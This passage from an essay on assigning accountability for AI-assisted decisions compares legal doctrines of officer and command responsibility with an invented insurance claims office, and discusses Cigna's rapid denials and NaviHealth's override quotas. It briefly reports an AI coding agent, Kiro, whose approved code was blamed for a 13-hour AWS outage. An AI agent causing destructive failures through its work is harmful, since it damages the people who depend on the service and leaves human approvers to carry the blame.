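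Under this doctrine, lack of authority is a defence. Because the law does not require what is "objectively impossible", a defendant can produce evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. The doctrine therefore keeps a control condition but drops the knowledge condition.

Park is a poor example of an ignorant executive because he had received a letter about Baltimore and an earlier one about similar conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. An investigator could reasonably argue on moral grounds that he should have checked whether his delegates were coping. The difficulty is that the doctrine would also apply to an officer who had received no warning.

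### Command responsibility

International criminal law holds commanders responsible for crimes they did not order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or "should have known" that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes or report them for prosecution.

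The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as a "material ability" to prevent or punish crimes. Formal rank is not required for it and does not prove it. In the case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, the judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, despite arguments about whether he had been formally appointed in time. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who was senior in the area, after finding that he had no authority over the camp. A tester who ignores the letters on a responsibility chart and looks at permissions and event logs does much the same.

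The knowledge standard varies. The Yugoslavia tribunal required that a commander had information putting them on notice of crimes, which would protect a commander whose subordinates told them nothing. The Rome Statute holds military commanders to a "should have known" standard, which seems to demand that they make more effort to find out. It is more lenient toward civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

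Distance can also limit what a commander is able to do. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic. In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held, among other things, that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate troops in another country. The decision remains controversial, partly because a leader can choose to stay far from the troops.

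Command responsibility concerns crimes committed by people, so it does not apply to mistakes made by software. It is still a useful comparison because judges applied both the control and knowledge conditions to some of the worst crimes, under intense pressure to convict somebody.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who bears the consequence | Control condition | Epistemic condition |
|---|---|---|---|
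| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Overseer must be able to override and stop the system | Overseer must be able to understand its limits and output |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployer | Authority | Competence and training |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Provider and deployer | None | Support for AI literacy |
| EU data protection, Article 22 | Organization that decides | Authority to change the decision | Competence, and all the relevant data |
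| UK data protection, Article 22A, with the draft guidance | Organization that decides | Discretion to alter the decision before it takes effect | Training, and the data behind the decision |
| Senior Managers Regime | The manager | Responsible for the activity, with reasonable steps available | What someone in that position could reasonably be expected to find out |
| Responsible corporate officer | The officer | Authority to prevent or correct; powerlessness is a defence | None |
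| Command responsibility | The commander | Effective control | Knew or should have known |
| Employer's liability for employees' faults | The employer | None over the particular act | None |

Every rule in the table that punishes a named individual for other people's conduct requires that the individual had some power, and all but one also require knowledge. An organization that disciplines a named person who had no power is therefore harsher than the doctrine under which Dotterweich was convicted. The claims manager in the invented office, who sets neither the threshold nor the staffing, could argue powerlessness far more convincingly than Park could.

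However, many legal tests concern power over a type of harm, while blame for a single denial requires power over that denial. For Park's liability, it was enough that he could have changed how the company ran its warehouses, even if he couldn't have caught a particular rodent. A lawyer and a moral philosopher could therefore agree on all the facts about the operations director and still disagree about the director's responsibility for one family's denied claim.

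### Departing from desert on purpose

The Supreme Court knew that Dotterweich might be innocent in the ordinary sense. It argued that someone has to bear the risk of bad drugs, and that people in the trade can at least find out about conditions in their own company, whereas customers are helpless. This is a version of the argument that strict accountability works as an incentive, and it has the same limit, which is probably why the court in *Park* allowed a defence of powerlessness.

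The argument is stronger for some penalties than for others. A $50 fine looks like a charge for running a risky business. But these offenses are crimes, with up to a year in prison, and a conviction implies wrongdoing in a way that a lost bonus does not. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an Iowa egg company after a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty but maintained that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge thought they should have known about the conditions on their farms, which made the sentences easier to defend. But it is very hard to justify a prison sentence to an executive who had no reason to suspect anything.

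The law also spares some people who deserve a penalty. A senior manager who behaves recklessly is not liable under the duty of responsibility if the firm happens not to break a rule, and others will avoid a penalty because regulators cannot prove their case. Data protection law exists to protect the claimant, not to judge what the officer deserves, and an officer's involvement can fail to be meaningful because of staffing that was not her fault.

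### Passing the legal test and failing the moral one

A person can meet the legal requirements for a role and still be the wrong person to blame. An officer with a certificate, a working override button and written authority has, on paper, the competence, training and authority that Article 26(2) requires. But if her queue leaves her two minutes per file, she may still fail the knowledge test for a wrong denial. A strict reading of "necessary support" might reveal this problem, but a checklist would not.

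Even an officer whose involvement was clearly meaningful may not deserve blame. She might read the whole file, weigh the evidence, use her own judgment and still overlook something subtle. The ICO's criteria describe how someone took part in a decision, so a careful officer who makes a mistake can meet all of them. So can an officer who denies a valid claim out of spite, and she is to blame.

A person can also meet the legal conditions for a penalty but not the moral conditions for blame. "Should have known" usually refers to what a reasonable person in that position would have known, and someone who is ill or was badly trained by the employer may be unable to meet that standard. A tribunal may consider this when it sets the penalty, but under the moral test it already bears on whether the person is to blame at all. A responsible corporate officer can meet every legal condition without having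 had any reason to look for a problem.

These laws also affect the evidence a tester will find. The ICO's draft sensibly tells organizations to record how the human was involved, but an organization that wants its decisions to count as human has an interest in recording that each reviewer had full authority, good training and all the relevant data. If a claim goes wrong, the same record suggests that the reviewer had everything needed to get it right. A record written to satisfy a regulator can therefore help create a moral crumple zone, so a tester should check its statements against the event logs and the time each officer spent on each file.

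## Test and repair a chart row by row

Testing a chart against one particular harm works best, because the same person can pass the tests for one decision and fail them for another. In the invented claims office, an officer denied a family's valid claim on 18 November without opening the file, after the AI system had misread a handwritten date. The tester runs every test on each role that had a part in the denial, then works out which rows of the chart to change.

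### The claims office, role by role

The time calculation comes first because it affects most of the other results. Each officer gets 200 claims a day, which leaves 2.1 minutes for each file, though a file takes 8 minutes to read. Reading them all would take 1,600 minutes, or almost 27 hours.

The tester also has to find out what each person could lose. Suppose the contracts, disciplinary records and meeting notes show the burdens in the second column.

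| Role in the invented office | Burden assigned | Control | Knowledge | Earlier choices | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims officer | A written warning for each upheld complaint | Could have reversed this denial, but could not read them all | No, she never opened the file | Missed the session on handwritten dates | Event log, a test reversal, the training invitation |
| Claims manager | Explain denials; lose £3,000 if reviewers uphold more than 24 complaints | Only over denials up to £5,000 that they reopen | Not of this error, but knew from 3 April that many denials went unread | Did not arrange a second session | Permissions, handover note, attendance list |
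| Model owner | Explain the threshold at a monthly meeting | Over the threshold and the model version | Had only the vendor's 97% figure | Never asked how often recommended denials were wrong | Settings log, emails to the vendor |
| Operations director | None so far | Over staffing | Knew from 12 January that files would go unread | Cut seven posts | The written warning and the reply to it |
| Vendor | Refund part of its fee if accuracy falls below 95% | Can retrain the model, but not change the version in use | Its engineers knew about handwritten dates | Barred engineers from contacting clients | Contract, monthly reports |
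| Compliance officer | None | Could only warn others | No | None found | Monthly reports, inbox |

The officer and the manager bear the heaviest burdens although they could do the least about unread files, and the director, who could have done the most, bears none. The tests can therefore justify adding to someone's burden as well as reducing it.

A written warning for the officer would be unfair, since she had neither the time to read every file nor the training to know that this one should come first. She can still owe the family an account of what she did.

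The manager's bonus clause mostly measures how persistent claimants are, which the manager does not control. The planted-error test suggested that about 79 wrong denials a day reach claimants, but few people appeal. In 2023 the newsroom ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal one type of denial. If 5% of the wrongly denied claimants complain here and reviewers uphold their complaints, about four complaints succeed each day, and the manager loses the year's bonus on the seventh working day. If almost nobody complained, the manager would keep the bonus while just as many valid claims went unpaid.

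The model owner has a weaker excuse. Asking the vendor how often recommended denials were wrong would have taken one email, and whoever sets the threshold for denials needs to know that. The owner may deserve blame for not asking, although the answer would not have identified the family's claim.

The vendor's refund clause shows that a burden can be written into a contract without affecting anyone. The planted-error test gave an estimate of about 94 wrong recommended denials a day. Even if every recommended payment is right, the system's accuracy is 90.6%, or 94.8% at the low end of the estimate (52 errors). Both figures are below the 95% in the contract. The vendor may owe the office a refund, but nobody has claimed it because nobody at the office measures accuracy. Before claiming it, the office would need to check the estimate against a sample of carefully reread files.

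### What each repair costs

Suppose an officer costs the office £40,000 a year. Some repairs add officers, and others only change the chart.

| Repair to the invented office | Officers needed | Extra wages a year | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every file | 20 | £600,000 | Errors that officers miss in files they read |
| Read only the recommended denials | 7 | £80,000 | Wrongful payments |
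| Recommend fewer denials | 5 | None | At least 49 invalid claims paid each day |
| Let the manager halt the system | 5 | None | Errors the manager never hears about |
| Make the director accountable for denials | 5 | None | All the wrong denials |
| Split the row between threshold and cases | 5 | None | The shortage of time |
| Ask the manager only to explain | 5 | None | All the wrong denials |
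| Withdraw the system | 20 | £600,000 | The officers' own errors |

Reading all 1,000 files takes 8,000 minutes. Nineteen officers would fall 20 minutes short, so the office needs twenty. The officers caught about two-thirds of the planted errors in the files they opened. At that rate, about 31 of the 94 wrong recommendations would still get through each day, even if officers read every file.

Reading the 300 recommended denials takes 2,400 minutes. Spending half a minute on each of the 700 payments brings the total to 2,750 minutes, which seven officers can manage. At the full minute officers spend on each payment now, the work would take eight officers. Seven officers would have 190 minutes left, or 27 each, for breaks, questions and training. This is tight, and it leaves too little time for a 12-minute report on each reversal. Officers who caught two-thirds of the errors would make about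 63 reversals a day, and the reports would take 756 minutes. The office would have to replace the report with a one-line reason.

The 30 seconds officers spend on each payment are also wasted, because nobody can check a claim that quickly, and they add up to 350 minutes a day. The office could pay these claims automatically, tell claimants so, and use the time to read 43 randomly chosen payments properly each day. If 2% of payments were wrong, the officers would find about 21 errors in a month of 25 working days. Most wrongful payments would still go through, but the office would know roughly how many there were.

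This repair depends on the system sending the right files to the officers. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of one model on one document-labelling task, oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not just on reviewers' competence. The study did not test how well reviewers performed. In the invented office, if a fault turned invalid claims into recommended payments, officers could catch it only by checking the payment sample, because those claims would not be among the denials.

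The model owner could instead set the threshold so that the AI recommends only 157 denials. Five officers could then read all of them and still click through the other 843 claims. But the office would pay 143 more claims a day, and even if these included all 94 wrongly flagged claims, 49 would be invalid. At £1,000 each, those 49 would cost the office £49,000 a day, which is more than an officer costs in a year.

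Most managers would hesitate to halt the system even if they had the authority, because with the system off, five officers could read 260 files a day and 740 claimants would have to wait. Halting becomes a more realistic option if the model owner can restore the previous version within an hour. The authority is still useless if no one tells the manager about a fault.

Making the director accountable instead of the manager is an improvement, because the director has real control over unread files. But the director still could not have known that the family's denial was wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reviewer approves three hundred proposals a day from an AI agent that can freeze loan accounts. It calls the reviewer a moral crumple zone. It argues that under data protection law the organization is responsible for the freezes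 and the remedy is to correct the agent's grounds for proposing them. This suggests that the invented office should fix how the system reads handwritten dates as well as change who is accountable for the denials.

Splitting the row makes one person responsible for the threshold and another for the individual case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful basis for the split. Its real-time layer corrects single outputs before they do harm, which is the officer's job. Its systemic layer watches results over many cases and retrains or redesigns the system, which is the model owner's job. Its compliance layer enforces laws and contracts. The split makes blame easier to assign, but an officer with 2.1 minutes per claim still cannot read the file.

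Of the ways to treat families fairly, asking the manager only to explain denials takes the fewest resources. If the office does nothing else, it is also the easiest way to avoid change, because the same number of families still go without money.

Withdrawing the system completely would take twenty officers, because a file takes eight minutes to read whether or not the AI has seen it. A table in *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI, suggests a more selective approach. It bases an AI's autonomy on how structured the task is, how easily someone can check the output, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has already done on that kind of task. Denials are structured but take effort to check, and a mistake can be serious, so they belong in the lowest tier even if the system's record is established. If its record is unproven, the table restricts the use of AI.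 The system could have more autonomy over payments because a mistaken payment does the claimant less harm. It can move to a higher tier only on evidence gathered at a lower one.

The office could therefore withdraw only the recommendations to deny. Officers would read the same 300 files in the same time, but without seeing the AI's recommendation. In the quiet-room test, officers working without recommendations found 43 of 50 errors. Officers might still guess that a file was in the pile because the AI had recommended denial. Mixing in the 43 sampled payments would make that guess slightly less reliable.

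A combination of these repairs seems best. Seven officers read every recommended denial along with the sampled payments, at first without seeing the recommendations. The office also splits the row, gives the manager the power to halt the system, and stops basing the manager's bonus on upheld complaints.

### The repaired chart

| Row on the repaired chart | Accountable | What they must bear | Reason for the name |
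|---|---|---|---|
| Decide a claim flagged for denial | The officer who reads it | Blame for a careless or spiteful decision | Has the documents, eight minutes and a working override |
| Set the threshold and choose the model version | Model owner | Blame for a setting they should have known was bad | Can change both, and now receives error rates for denials |
| Employ enough officers to read every flagged claim | Operations director | Blame, and a bonus tied to the number of unread files | Sets the staffing |
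| Explain and reopen denials | Claims manager | A duty to explain | Signs the replies and can now reopen a denial of any size |
| Halt the system when someone reports a fault | Claims manager | Blame for ignoring a report | Can reach the officers, the model owner and the vendor at once |
| Sample payments and unchallenged denials | Compliance officer | Blame for keeping quiet about the results | Has no target for speed or cost |
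| Report faults in the model on the same day | Vendor's lead engineer | A duty to explain; the vendor pays any refund | Usually learns of a fault first |
| Investigate serious errors | Head of internal audit | A duty to explain the findings | Set neither the threshold nor the staffing |

The manager's name is still on the chart, but the manager is no longer accountable for every denial. The director's new bonus depends on something the director controls, which was not true of the manager's old bonus. The vendor also has to let its engineer contact the office, or her row will have the same fault as the old chart.

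*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that before deploying an AI system that runs experiments, an institution should settle who authorizes and monitors the work, who can suspend the system, who verifies the results, who investigates failures, who reports incidents and who is accountable. Comparing a chart with this list can reveal missing rows. The old chart assigned nobody to suspend the system or investigate failures. The repaired chart still has no row for the decision to introduce a new AI system, which should probably be assigned to the director too.

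No published study seems to have evaluated role charts for AI work. *HADA* (2025) includes a RACI matrix for a lender's AI-assisted loan decisions, but only as an example. It keeps strategy with business managers and technical responsibility with data scientists. McDaniel (2026), an adviser at the consultancy Gartner, thinks AI can fill the "responsible" role but a human must fill the "accountable" one. McDaniel also recommends continual AI training for the accountable person, but tests neither recommendation.

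Gaube and colleagues come closest to an evaluation. They made an initial template for documenting who oversees an AI system and how, and applied it to several fields. This suggests the template suits different kinds of work, but it doesn't show that organizations using it catch more errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI at work is only beginning.

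The office could produce some evidence of its own by planting errors again after the repair. But because the repair would add officers and change the chart at the same time, the office could not tell which had caused any improvement in the catch rate. Changing the chart first and hiring a month later would help separate the two effects, but files would go unread for another month.

### Reviewers at Cigna

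The best-documented case of reviewers without enough time comes from the insurer Cigna. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, and Cigna employs doctors called medical directors to do this. The company also uses a system called PxDx, which compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of accepted diagnoses. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, the medical directors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

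One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. At four minutes each, it would be more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. For comparison, ProPublica cites court testimony in a case involving another insurer, Aetna, that a medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year.

Cigna rejects this account. Its page about the process describes simple software that matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, without algorithms or AI. Cigna says that it pays 94% of these claims automatically and that medical directors review the mismatches. If that is right, PxDx is a poor example of AI, but it still illustrates a review problem, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial cannot have read the file. The process also resembles the repair in which people read only the flagged claims, which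 works only if they actually read them.

Cost helps explain why the reviews were so fast. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list, officials expected about 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a denial. A proper review would have cost more than it saved. It seems the system saved money only because nobody spent long on each file, so putting a more careful doctor's name on the denials would not have repaired it.

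A court has considered whether such a signature counts as a doctor's decision. The plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects the reading that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors spending 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. He had to treat the allegations as true at that stage, so the order does not establish what Cigna did. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and a trial was scheduled for 30 November 2027.

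Another Cigna doctor had the authority to decide properly but says she was not given the time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed requests prepared by nurses. No AI was involved. In one file, a nurse entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's. In another, a nurse recommended refusing a neck scan for a patient whose injury was to the hip. Day found such errors by reading the records, but this made her slower than most of her colleagues.

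Cigna's dashboard for early 2022 allowed four minutes to handle a request to approve treatment in advance. In October 2020 the company had put Day on an improvement plan that required a productivity score of at least 70%, and warned that she could lose her job. She says that when she asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, nobody would tell her. So she had the formal power to approve a treatment and could learn what was wrong with a file if she took the time, but she risked dismissal for taking it. If she had hurried and wrongly denied a request, she would have had a strong excuse, but she could not have claimed that she had no choice.

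Cigna calls Day a disgruntled former employee and says it expects thorough reviews. It says it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing and that an internal process found no wrongdoing in her case.

To work out how the score probably operated, the reporters multiplied the number of cases by the minutes allowed for each and divided by the time worked. This formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors on the dashboard, although Cigna said it might be inaccurate. A tester can use the same method. In the invented office, with 2.1 minutes allowed for each claim, an officer who properly reads 52 files a day would score 26%. To reach 70%, she would have to clear 140, at three minutes each. A manager who sets that target has decided that she will not read most of the files, even if the policy asks her to.

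### How a review goes wrong

A tester who relies on job descriptions can mistake authority on paper for control. At NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, an algorithm predicts how long patients will need in rehabilitation. Its doctors had the final decision on whether to keep paying, but Ross and Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT in 2023 that a supervisor had said one of them "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The case managers who knew the patients could only make recommendations. NaviHealth said that it trains its doctors to read all the documents. A tester can check for control by asking about the last few times someone used a power and what happened next. If the person has never used it, the tester should have them try it, for example by halting the invented office's system for ten minutes.

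An override quota can penalize employees for overriding an algorithm even though they keep the power to do so. Ross and Herman report that NaviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted, and former employees said they risked dismissal if they missed it. If a case manager's patients had 1,000 predicted days in total, the target would allow about ten extra days among them, however ill they were. UnitedHealth said it does not give employees incentives to use the tool to deny care, and that its medical directors apply Medicare's coverage rules.

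Few organizations write down a quota, but one can show up as a pattern in the logs. The officers in the invented office overturn 15 of the 300 recommended denials on a typical day. If they decided each case on its merits, the number would vary by chance, usually between about 8 and 22. If they overturned exactly 15 every day for a month, or stopped each afternoon after the fifteenth, the tester should ask who had set a limit. Daily variation does not rule out a quota, because the limit could be monthly.

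Someone may also rewrite the chart after the harm. Suppose the file history shows that a row making officers accountable for checking handwritten dates first appeared on 20 November, two days after the family's denial. The officer could not have followed that rule on the 18th, though it may be sensible for the future. The tester should use the chart that people could see on the day of the decision, and the office should keep dated copies where managers cannot edit them.

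Even without a new chart, the people nearest to a failure can be blamed for it. McDaniel describes a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The *Financial Times* had attributed the outage to an AI coding agent called Kiro, but AWS blamed the human supervisors who had approved the agent's code for use. McDaniel accepts that these supervisors were accountable. They may have been, but a tester would first want to know how much code they had to approve, how much time they had and whether they could refuse.

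People can also use the tests to avoid duties they could meet. In the repaired office, each of the seven officers reads about 49 files a day at eight minutes each, which takes 392 of her 420 minutes. Suppose an officer leaves 15 flagged claims unread and says she ran out of time. If the log shows two hours without activity and her colleagues finished similar files, her excuse probably fails. The tester should still look at the files she did read, because Day was slow for a good reason. If the officer caught errors that her colleagues missed, eight minutes may be too little for a careful reading, and the staffing calculation needs to change.

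Managers have more ways than officers to make themselves fail the tests. A model owner who asks the vendor to stop sending error reports will fail the knowledge test for every later denial, but only because of that request. The tester should ask each person what information, training or help they have turned down, and check the answer with whoever offered it.
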